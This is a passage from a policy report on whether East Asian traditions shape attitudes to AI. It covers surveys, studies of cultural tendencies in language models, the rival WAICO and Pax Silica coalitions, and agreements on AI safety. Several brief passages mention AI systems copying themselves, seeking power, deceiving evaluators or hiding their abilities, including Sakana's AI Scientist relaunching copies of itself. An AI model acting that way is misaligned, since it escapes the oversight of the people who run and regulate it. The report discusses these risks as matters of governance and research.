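In the main study, 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people each read about one of six imaginary AI systems, such as one for managing a home, one for helping with learning or one for monitoring endangered species. They rated how important it was to control what the AI did and to feel connected with it. They then picked the description closer to their ideal AI from each of nine pairs. The lower half of the table shows four of these pairs.

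| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| AI should have feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| AI should have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| AI should need care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| AI should interact on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

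The groups differed least on control, which matters most for AI safety. Group membership accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers about control, compared with 17% for connection and 33% for the nine choices together. The Chinese participants still considered control important, but they rated connection about as highly, whereas the European Americans rated connection far below control.

### Is culture the cause?

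A habit of picking the middle of a scale cannot explain the differences in the nine choices, because each choice had only two options. The differences remained when the team adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. This adjustment was necessary because the Chinese group was on average almost nine years younger than the European American group, and 70% of it was male, compared with 46%. The team excluded recruits who failed the attention checks, about a third of the Chinese and a tenth of the European Americans, but including them did not change the results.

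A more serious problem is that Ge and colleagues measured people's models of the self in the first study and their wishes about AI in the second, with separately recruited groups, so they could not check whether the more interdependent individuals were the ones who wanted connection. They could link the two only through group averages, and Chinese and American participants also differ in government, schooling, news coverage and the AI products they use. The researchers also did not ask participants about Confucian or Buddhist beliefs.

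Comparing regions within China is one way to separate these influences. Psychologists have found that people from its rice-growing regions, where farmers had to share water and labour, tend to be more interdependent than people from wheat-growing regions. Both groups live under the same government and use much the same apps. If interdependence produces the wish for connection with AI, that wish should be stronger in the rice regions. Ge and colleagues mentioned the regional differences but did not test them.

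The meaning of "control" is also uncertain. Someone may be happy to let an AI teaching assistant choose the next exercise and still insist that the school be able to switch it off. None of the six scenarios describes a system that resists correction, and the study did not define "autonomy". The team also say that they do not know whether stated preferences predict how people behave with real systems, and that their new measures need more validation.

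In 2025 the psychologists Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine extended the comparison to Japan. They reported that students of East Asian heritage at a Canadian university expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than students of European heritage did, a useful comparison because both groups lived in the same country. Adults in China and Japan were also more favourable towards chatbots than Americans were, apparently because they were readier to attribute human qualities to technology. These findings support techno-animism more than the older studies of attitudes to robots did, but being willing to chat with a machine is very different from being willing to let it act without supervision.

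### How the four countries compare

International polls have much larger samples but use simpler questions. The broadest is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG that surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including all four countries in this report. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, including Japan and South Korea. Ipsos (2026) gives newer figures for excitement about AI.

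| | China | Japan | South Korea | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI systems, out of 7 (Melbourne/KPMG) | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Benefits of AI, out of 5 (Melbourne/KPMG) | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Risks of AI, out of 5 (Melbourne/KPMG) | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Present laws are adequate, out of 7 (Melbourne/KPMG) | 5.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
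| More concerned than excited (Pew) | – | 28% | 16% | – | 50% |
| Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew) | – | 41% | 55% | – | 44% |
| Excited about AI (Ipsos) | 83% | – | 74% | 61% | – |

The four countries differ from one another as much as they differ from the West. Average trust ranges from 3.2 in Finland to 5.3 in Nigeria across all 47 countries, and the gap between Japan and China is about 70% of that range. Japan is much closer to the United States than to China. In the Pew survey, Japan's results almost match Germany's. In Japan, 28% were mainly concerned, 55% equally concerned and excited, and 16% mainly excited, compared with 29%, 53% and 17% in Germany. Since Shinto does not explain the German figures, attitudes like Japan's can arise without it.

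Although Japan and South Korea share a Confucian heritage with China, only 7% of Japanese adults and 21% of South Koreans trusted China to regulate AI effectively, while 41% and 58% trusted the United States, their ally.

Across the 47 countries, Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people thought AI needed regulating and 43% thought existing laws were adequate. High trust in AI can coexist with support for safeguards. In a comparison of 17 countries, respondents in China and Singapore rated the importance of assurance mechanisms, meaning checks that make AI more trustworthy, at 5.8 and 5.9 on average, compared with 5.5 in the United States and 5.0 in Japan, the lowest of the 17.

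Singaporeans are also unusually likely to trust their government to regulate AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 81% do, compared with an average of 54% across the countries surveyed and 31% in the United States. This trust could reflect communitarian values or decades of competent administration.

### Why the averages mislead

Japanese respondents rated both the benefits and the risks of AI at 3.1 out of 5, close to the midpoint. In a heatmap in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), Japan consistently has some of the lowest rates of agreement with eight statements on subjects that include excitement and nervousness. The Japanese may be unusually indifferent to AI, or they may avoid strong answers on any subject. In the 1990s Chuansheng Chen and colleagues found that school pupils in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint of rating scales more often than North American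 pupils did. Asking people to weigh benefits against risks in a single question partly addresses this problem. On that measure Japan scored 4.0 out of 7, between the United States at 3.7 and China at 5.1, so the difference between Japan and China is probably not just due to how people use rating scales.

The wording of a question can also change the result. Ipsos found that 74% of South Koreans were excited about AI, but in Pew's survey a year earlier only 22% were more excited than concerned. These figures are compatible because Pew asked whether people were more excited, more concerned or equally both, and 61% of South Koreans chose "equally".

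A national average also hides large differences within a country. Among Japanese adults aged 50 and over, 38% were more concerned than excited, compared with 14% of those under 35. That 24-point gap is slightly larger than the one between Japan and the United States. Older Japanese people have presumably had more exposure to Buddhist and Shinto practice, so their greater concern does not fit easily with the idea that these traditions make people calm about AI. However, older people worry more in most countries.

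Experience with AI is a strong alternative to culture as an explanation for these attitudes. The share of people with some training or education in AI is 64% in China, 45% in Singapore, 36% in South Korea and 21% in Japan, and the countries rank in the same order on trust. Within South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. The influence could run the other way, since people who like AI are more likely to take a course in it, and four countries are too few to settle the matter. Familiarity also does not explain everything, since the Chinese participants in Ge and colleagues' study reported less familiarity with AI than the Americans did.

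Economic optimism may also explain Chinese trust in AI, since people who have seen new technology arrive along with rising incomes may reasonably expect the same from AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, against 39% in advanced ones. They count China as an emerging economy, following the International Monetary Fund. The countries closest to China on trust are India at 5.2, Egypt at 4.9 and the United Arab Emirates at 4.8, none of which has a Confucian past. A Confucian explanation of Chinese optimism would have to account for why Egyptians share it and the Japanese do not.

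The Chinese sample probably exaggerates that optimism somewhat. About three-quarters of respondents had a university degree, city dwellers were over-represented, and people over 65 made up 10% of the sample instead of a representative 17%. The pattern across countries was the same after adjusting for age and education, but this adjustment cannot fully make up for the villagers the survey did not reach. Respondents in China may also hesitate to tell a pollster that the country's laws are inadequate.

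Philosophical traditions change too slowly to explain recent shifts in attitudes to AI. Between 2022 and 2024, willingness to rely on AI fell in Japan from 4.0 to 3.3 out of 7, the largest drop among the 17 countries with figures for both years. China was the only one of the 17 where worry about AI fell. A tradition might still explain a lasting difference between two countries, but in 2022 Japan had the same score for willingness to rely on AI as Canada and the Netherlands.

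### Fear of losing control

Most of these questions concern AI in daily life, so they are a poor guide to what people think about losing control of it. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a more relevant 2026 poll, in which the British firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan and Singapore, about their worries. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common, along with job losses and misuse, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

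The most pessimistic countries were the United States and Canada, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria was the most optimistic, ahead of Vietnam, India and Brazil. Of these four, only Vietnam has a long Confucian history, so the order again fits economic expectations better than tradition. Zhang and Johnson do not give separate figures for Japanese or Singaporean fears of losing control, and the poll did not cover China or South Korea. Western results cannot substitute for the missing data. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, warns against generalising from its findings because attitudes can vary significantly across cultures and regions.

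In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers from Asia expected an even chance of this within about 30 years, and those from North America within about 74. The forecasts are long out of date, and expecting such machines sooner is not the same as fearing them, but the survey shows that it is unsafe to generalise from philosophers. Song reported that many Chinese philosophers did not expect machines to surpass people, while Asian AI researchers expected it decades sooner than North American researchers did.

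### Language models that answer differently in Chinese

Researchers have also looked for cultural tendencies in AI models themselves. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT a large set of psychological measures in English and Chinese, then repeated the comparison with ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. The measures covered social orientation, which is again the difference between independent and interdependent selves, and cognitive style. An analytic thinker concentrates on an object and its properties, while a holistic thinker gives more weight to context and relationships. If a colleague arrives late, an analytic thinker might blame his laziness, while a holistic thinker might blame the trains.

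Both models gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese, and more independent and analytic ones in English. The difference also affected practical advice, with GPT more likely in Chinese to recommend advertisements that appealed to relationships with others. MIT Sloan, the business school where Lu works, says the two patterns reflect values common in China and in the United States. The likely reason is that a model learns to continue text as its writers would, and people who write in Chinese differ on average from people who write in English.

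Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, accept that Lu and colleagues observed the pattern, but argue that it depends on the particular models and tasks. When they tested a wider range of models with more test items, the language of the prompt had little effect. The objection is serious because small changes in a question's format can shift a model's answers more than people's answers differ between cultures.

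In late 2025, another team compared models' answers with those of human survey respondents. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 both answered like Americans, and neither model's answers came close to those of Chinese respondents, even when the researchers asked in Chinese or told the model to take a Chinese perspective. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to shift. So a Chinese company can build a model whose answers look American, and findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

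Even if Lu and colleagues are right, a model's interdependent answers in Chinese are some evidence that Chinese writing contains interdependent ideas, but not of how many Chinese people hold them now, because the training text also includes old books, translations and official publications. Lu and colleagues also did not measure what a model does when someone tries to shut it down, so their results cannot show whether a Chinese prompt makes a model easier or harder to control.

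### Counting words in policy documents

To test the common picture of a clash of civilisations, Hine and Floridi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, used similar software tools to compare AI policy documents from the Obama, Trump and Biden years with Chinese national and local plans. The software listed each document's 20 most distinctive words, meaning those frequent in that document but not in writing generally. It also scored how positive and how emotional each text was.

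The Chinese national documents were mostly positive in tone and focused on development, especially "innovation" (*chuangxin*) and applications of technology. The American documents covered a wider range of subjects, used more emotional language and focused more on their rival. The full report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentions China 205 times, while only one Chinese national document mentions America, and it does so eight times.

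Hine and Floridi also found the Chinese documents more consistent. Seven words were among the most distinctive in at least three-quarters of the Chinese documents, while no word met that threshold in the American ones. But their averages imply that there were only four Chinese national documents and 16 American ones, so a word had to be distinctive in only three Chinese texts but in 12 American texts, which came from three presidencies and from both Congress and the White House. This imbalance may explain much of the apparent consistency.

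The program found 418 substantial matches between local Chinese plans and a 2017 national action plan. Shenzhen and the Nansha district had copied the same section on health care in full. Hine and Floridi wonder whether some local governments were merely completing a formality to show loyalty to the Party. If officials copy whole sections, repeated terms, whether "harmony" or "innovation", are weak evidence of shared belief.

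Hine and Floridi attribute the differences between the two governments to each country's philosophy of technology, which they think history, politics and economics have shaped over a long time. Older traditions could be part of that history, but the word counts do not support one source over another. A ministry of industry in any country might mention innovation and applications often in a development plan.

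### From attitudes to policy

Public attitudes can connect a tradition to AI policy only if governments act on them. In the four countries, AI policy often doesn't match the attitudes found in polls.

AI regulation in South Korea and Japan is roughly the reverse of what public opinion would suggest. Of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, South Korea had the smallest share of people who were mainly concerned about AI, but it has a binding AI law with safety duties for large models. Japanese people are more concerned and trust their government less to regulate AI, but their law has no penalties. Policy and opinion also differ in China. Chinese participants in Ge and colleagues' study considered control over AI less important than American participants did, yet Xi Jinping wants AI "always under human control". Worry among the Chinese public fell between 2022 and 2024, but China's standards committee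 first described an AI that seeks power in 2024.

Singapore fits better, since people who trust their government may be content with voluntary frameworks. But they would probably also accept strict laws, as they have on religious harmony, so their trust does not predict which the government will choose.

The link between opinion and policy is clearest in Japan, where the Cabinet Office cited public concern to justify the AI Promotion Act and then set out to dispel that concern. Another government could have used the same concern to justify penalties on developers.

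## International coordination: who joins what, and why

If a common heritage shaped how China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore see AI, the four countries should at least sometimes act together on AI. Membership of international bodies is a stricter test of this than the vocabulary governments use, because joining one usually displeases another government. In 2025 and 2026, two rival groups were recruiting members. Japan, South Korea and Singapore helped to launch the American group, while China founded the other.

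### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and for a year no country announced that it would join. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists ten African and twelve Asian countries among them. The other seven were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Japan, South Korea and Singapore did not sign.

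Apart from China, none of the 29 has a long history of Confucian government. Indonesia recognises Confucianism as one of its six official religions, but very few Indonesians practise it. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar are mostly Buddhist, though their Theravada Buddhism differs a good deal from the schools that shaped Japan.

The best evidence for the heritage explanation came two weeks later, on 31 July, when Vietnam signed alongside Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania and Togo, according to the state broadcaster CCTV (2026). Vietnam held Confucian examinations for its officials until 1919. It also has a ruling communist party and a long border with China, so politics and geography could also explain why it signed. Japan and South Korea help to separate these explanations because they share the Confucian heritage but not communist rule, and neither signed on either occasion.

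China was the first country to ratify the WAICO agreement, after its legislature voted to do so on 6 November (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)). By 9 November, when Xinhua reported a foreign ministry briefing, China counted 38 founding members. The ministry's spokesman said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will be an independent intergovernmental body that promotes cooperation and global governance and ensures that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua mentions no power to inspect a developer, bind a member or halt a model. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) lists China's concrete offers, which are 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres in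 several regions, and wider access to Mazu, a weather-warning platform. The platform shares its name with the sea goddess whom fishermen along the South China coast ask for protection, but the name has no bearing on how the software works.

Members have been frank about what they want from WAICO. Russia's deputy prime minister hopes to promote Russian AI abroad, and an Indonesian deputy minister speaks of "equitable technology transfer". WAICO would be an odd place to set rules for the most powerful systems. Starr notes that, besides China, the only members in the top thirty of one global AI index are Brazil, Russia and Malaysia, which rank between 24th and 29th. For now, a WAICO rule on superintelligence would in practice apply almost only to Chinese companies.

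The fullest account of WAICO's principles is in the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), which China issued as chair of the July conference and the news site Jiemian published. WAICO is to respect the UN Charter, equality, the sovereignty of countries and "the diversity of civilizations". The statement does not use the word "harmony" or mention any philosopher. This makes sense for a body whose members include Oman, Ethiopia and Cuba, since few of them would have joined an explicitly Confucian organisation.

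Respect for diversity can still help a government deflect criticism of how it uses AI. In one of its fifteen points China asks that AI "always remains under human control", and in another it asks for respect for each country's culture and social system. If a member uses AI to track dissidents and its officials can stop the system at any time, the AI is under human control, and the member will probably answer foreign critics by citing sovereignty. This is close to the misuse of culture that Pak-Hang Wong warned about, although a government could deflect the same criticism by citing sovereignty without mentioning culture.

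### The coalition in Washington

Pax Silica began with a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. The Korea Times (2025) describes its aim as a "trusted" supply chain for AI and critical minerals, at a time when the United States wants to counter China's influence in both. Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Britain and Israel. By July 2026 it had 24 members, including India, Qatar, Argentina and the European Union.

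None of the three Asian founders cited philosophical values to explain its decision. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) spoke of economic security. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), stressed that the declaration was non-binding and that the summit had discussed opportunities for companies and investors. An academic interviewed by Fortune (2025) thought the Americans had picked Japan and South Korea because advanced chip manufacturing depends on them. If so, the choice had little to do with either country's Confucian tradition.

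Members of Pax Silica treat computing power, silicon, minerals and energy as shared strategic assets, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. It isn't a safety body, so joining it reveals little about how a government sees loss of control over AI. Membership shows whom a government expects to depend on, and Japan, South Korea and Singapore chose differently from China on that question.

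The choice is somewhat awkward for South Korea and Singapore. Asia Society reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and urged countries to rely on partnership with the United States. But South Korea's Naver sells "sovereign AI", and Singapore funds its own family of regional models. Both governments evidently want American chips while keeping their local models.

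In August 2026, Reuters saw a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. The Jerusalem Post's reprint of the Reuters story, *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, quotes the letter's central warning: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The drafters wrote that countries cannot belong to both Pax Silica and initiatives whose expectations conflict with America's. They did not name China. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when officials meant to send it or whether they might still change it.

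Kazakhstan was the only country then known to belong to both the American and Chinese AI initiatives. It has minerals that the United States wants, and its president spoke at the Shanghai conference. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* attributes the dual membership to the country's need for technology from both superpowers and its wish for a say in the rules. Those reasons would apply to almost any middle-sized country, including Singapore.

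### Singapore's invitation

China has invited Singapore to take part in WAICO. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reports that the government told parliament in September it would consider the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China and other partners. ASEAN, South-East Asia's regional association, has no common position on WAICO or Pax Silica. Five of its members signed the WAICO agreement on the first day, while Singapore and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica.

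As of mid-September Singapore was still weighing the matter. The Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (2026), in a summary of foreign reports, sets out the considerations on each side:

- *For joining.* Singapore could get a larger say in AI standards, if WAICO turns out to be independent and to do real work. It could also obtain technology that it can't develop at home, and depend less on the United States.
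- *Against joining.* The United States might shut Singapore out of Pax Silica or restrict its access to technology, and partners in the American camp might become warier of it.

Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, stressed interoperability, meaning that companies should not have to satisfy incompatible standards in different countries. This is again the reasoning of a trading hub. About three-quarters of Singapore's residents are ethnic Chinese, and its leaders spent the 1990s defending Asian values, yet the country has been discussing a Chinese organisation in terms of market access and retaliation rather than cultural kinship. Some of this reticence may be deliberate. Since independence, Singapore's leaders have taken care not to look like an outpost of China to their Malay and Indonesian neighbours, so they had reason to keep quiet about kinship even if they felt it. But Malaysia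 and Indonesia have also joined WAICO, which makes that worry less pressing.

### What all four have signed

Membership in rival groups makes the four countries look more different than they are. All four have endorsed some international texts on AI, and comparing these with the texts that only some of them endorsed helps to show what divides them.

| | China | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
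| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WAICO, July 2026 | Yes | No | No | Invited |

Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all signed the final statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The four countries have thus agreed on general texts about AI alongside a very mixed group of countries. China is missing only from the narrower groups that the United States and its partners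 formed among themselves.

Britain and South Korea hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which calls for cooperation to protect democratic values, the rule of law and human rights, among other aims. China took no part in that session, perhaps because of a disagreement about values.

But the next day's statement weakens that conclusion. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union described severe risks, such as models that help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. China attended the ministers' session but did not sign. Yet China and the signatories disagreed little about the dangers themselves. China's standards committee described self-copying AI four months later, and has since written about models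 that deceive their evaluators.

The leaders of China, Japan and South Korea also met in Seoul that month, on 27 May, for their first three-way summit in more than four years. In their joint declaration, they did little more on AI than recognise that communication about it matters. If a common philosophy were drawing the three countries together on AI, they would probably have agreed on more.

Defenders of the cultural claim can reasonably reply that the three countries might share an outlook even if their alliances keep them apart. Membership lists can't refute this. But if a shared outlook never outweighs an alliance, diplomats can't use it to predict which countries will sign which agreements.

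### Agreements among companies and scientists

Companies found it easier than governments to sign agreements across geopolitical divides. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including China's Zhipu, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from the United States. None was Japanese or Singaporean. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

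This promise is stricter than anything the four governments had required by law, and the companies could make it without agreeing on why the risks matter. They could agree quickly partly because each would set its own thresholds. No outside body could object when, two years later, Naver dropped loss of control from the risks in its framework.

Scientists have gone further into detail. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in October 2023 and bring together researchers who are mostly from China, North America and Europe. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. They proposed five red lines:

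1. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
2. None should unduly increase its own power and influence.
3. None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
4. None should carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself.
5. None should be able to consistently mislead its makers or regulators about whether it can cross the other four lines.

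Confucians, Buddhists and atheists could all accept this list because it describes what a system must not do without saying why. But it needs a lot more work before it could serve as a set of rules. In one run in 2024, Sakana's AI Scientist kept launching new copies of itself, and somebody would have to decide whether that breached the first line or was just a badly written loop. "Unduly" in the second line is even harder to apply, since an agent that wins its company more customers is gaining a kind of influence.

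AI development has also outpaced the list. In 2026 both the Chinese standards committee and the Japanese Cabinet Office said that AI was already helping to create better AI. The first line permits this if a human approves each step, but that approval means less as the steps get faster. The scientists signed as individuals, so no state has broken a promise.

Singapore hosted the next large effort, a meeting of more than a hundred people from eleven countries in April 2025. In May they published the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Contributors came from American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and from Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University. Xue Lan, who had chaired China's expert committee in 2019, was a co-author. The *Singapore Consensus* sorts research into three areas: measuring a system's risks, building systems that are trustworthy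 from the start, and keeping control of systems after release.

The most useful idea in the document is that rivals can share some research without giving up much of their competitive advantage. Aircraft makers compete for orders but exchange information about accidents, because a crash frightens passengers away from all of them. The document applies the same reasoning to AI research. A method that detects when a model is hiding its abilities is a good candidate for sharing, since a Chinese laboratory that learns it from an American one becomes safer without becoming much more capable. Training methods are a poor candidate, even those intended for safety, because they often make a model more useful as well.

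The Singapore Consensus covers what to study, which is much easier to agree on than what to forbid, and it doesn't require anyone to stop doing anything. But it brought together people whose governments were then fighting over chips, and it needed no agreement on values beyond a wish to avoid accidents.

### Misunderstanding or rivalry

In 2020, before most of this happened, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues published *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. Zeng Yi was one of the five authors, so the paper is itself an example of what it recommends. It deals with cooperation between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other. The argument has three parts:

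- People overestimate how far the two sides disagree about fundamental values. Much of the mistrust comes from misunderstanding. A standard example is China's social credit system, which many Western reports described as one national score for every citizen, when it was really a patchwork of local schemes and blacklists.
- Cooperation doesn't need agreement on everything. Two countries can set common standards for the safety of self-driving cars while they continue to differ over surveillance.
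- People can agree on a practice without agreeing on the principle behind it, as Charles Taylor had argued about human rights.

They recommend translation of key documents, exchanges of researchers and joint work on subjects that cross cultures.

Since then, the second and third claims have held up well. The Bletchley and Paris texts, the red lines and the Singapore Consensus are all agreements between people who disagree about much else. In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted an American resolution on trustworthy AI without a vote, and China was among its many sponsors. A few months later the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, with American support.

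The first claim is more doubtful. Several groups, including DigiChina and Georgetown's CSET, now publish English translations of important Chinese texts, sometimes within days. If misunderstanding were the main source of mistrust, these translations should have reduced it. Instead, relations over AI got worse, with American export controls on advanced chips from October 2022 and then the competition between Pax Silica and WAICO. When American officials drafted their letter about choosing sides, they understood China's organisation well enough. They wanted partners to stay out of it, Reuters reported, to deny China resources in the race for the best AI.

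ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues could answer that translations don't help people who never read them. Jensen Huang was wrong to say that nobody in China talks about AI doom, but beliefs like his can still influence policy. An American official who thinks Beijing is indifferent to the danger will see no point in proposing a joint limit.

A further objection is that mistrust can be well informed. A reader who learns that *anquan* covers the Party's hold on power as well as faulty software may trust Chinese safety rules less. A Chinese reader of the State Department's draft would have similar grounds for suspicion. In such cases, readers understand the conflict better but are no closer to resolving it.

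The official talks between the American and Chinese governments show both kinds of trouble. At the first, in Geneva in May 2024, the American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its technology. They issued no joint statement, although each side understood the other's complaint.

Chinese state media have also attacked calls to slow AI down as a Cold War tactic. This criticizes the motives of those who make them but doesn't address whether they are right about the danger. It is also somewhat at odds with the cautious pieces that *China Daily* and *Qiushi* printed in the same year. The suspicion has some basis, though, because a pause that froze the present ranking would benefit the country in the lead, and export controls are meant to keep China behind. Some Americans have the opposite fear, that China would use a pause to catch up. Neither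 fear depends on a view about harmony or the self. Inspectors who could verify that both sides had stopped training would ease both fears far more than a conference on comparative ethics would.

"Cold War" is also an odd term of criticism here, because the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 cited the Cold War as a precedent for cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union shared no philosophy and had little trust in each other, but they limited their missiles by treaty and used satellites to count them. A similar treaty on AI would be harder to verify, because satellites can find missile silos, and perhaps data centres, but can't show what a data centre is running.

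When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, amid talk of joint guardrails for AI, a single sentence about nuclear weapons already offered a modest model of what such a guardrail could look like.

### One sentence that both sides could sign

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their own records of the meeting, which matters because such records are often barely recognizable as accounts of the same conversation.

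The parties had no need to agree on why. A number of reasons lead to the same sentence:

- An American general may care about the chain of command and the laws of war, which require a responsible person to give the order.
- A Chinese official may care about the Party's command of the army, which a machine that launched by itself would break as surely as a mutinous officer would.
- A Confucian may recall that Mencius told a king that only a ruler with no taste for killing could unite the world. She may also want someone in the room who can remonstrate.
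- A Buddhist may think that intention is what makes an act of killing good or bad, and want the decision to rest with a person whose conscience could hold him back.
- A survivor of Hiroshima needs no theory at all.

A case from September 1983 supports all of them. A Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, because sunlight on clouds had triggered it.

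The different reasons for supporting the Lima sentence lead to different interpretations of it. Suppose an AI-based warning system reports to a president, with 97% confidence, that an attack is under way and that he has ten minutes to respond. He reads the screen and gives the order. A human made the decision, which meets the requirement in the Lima sentence and would satisfy an official who cares only about who has the authority. The Confucian and the Buddhist would probably consider this insufficient, as Petrov's example suggests it is. Petrov saved the situation in 1983 by doubting the machine, and this president has no time to do so.

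In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, which would cover warning systems as well as the order itself. In Lima the American and Chinese presidents affirmed only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, probably for military reasons. A promise about warning systems invites questions about how those systems work, which nuclear powers dislike answering, and China was then building up its early warning.

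In the Lima sentence, each side promised only what it would have done anyway, since no leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war on his behalf. Neither side can inspect the other. Such promises still have some value, because they give diplomats something to cite if evidence of an automated launch system appears, and they make it harder for a general to propose one.

Who proposed a commitment also mattered. Two months before Lima, South Korea hosted a conference on military AI, and about sixty countries, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, endorsed its final document, which called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse it, but accepted much the same idea from the American president in November. A difference in values can hardly explain the change, since two months is too short for Chinese values to have shifted.

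Conventional weapons are a harder case because an army may want the machine to decide. China told UN talks in 2018 that a ban should cover weapons with five features, one of which is that nobody can stop them once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would not affect most autonomous drones. South Korea has tested armed sentry robots near its border with North Korea, so it also has reason to prefer a narrow definition. Both governments could sign a text that requires "human control" over weapons and continue developing the ones they have.
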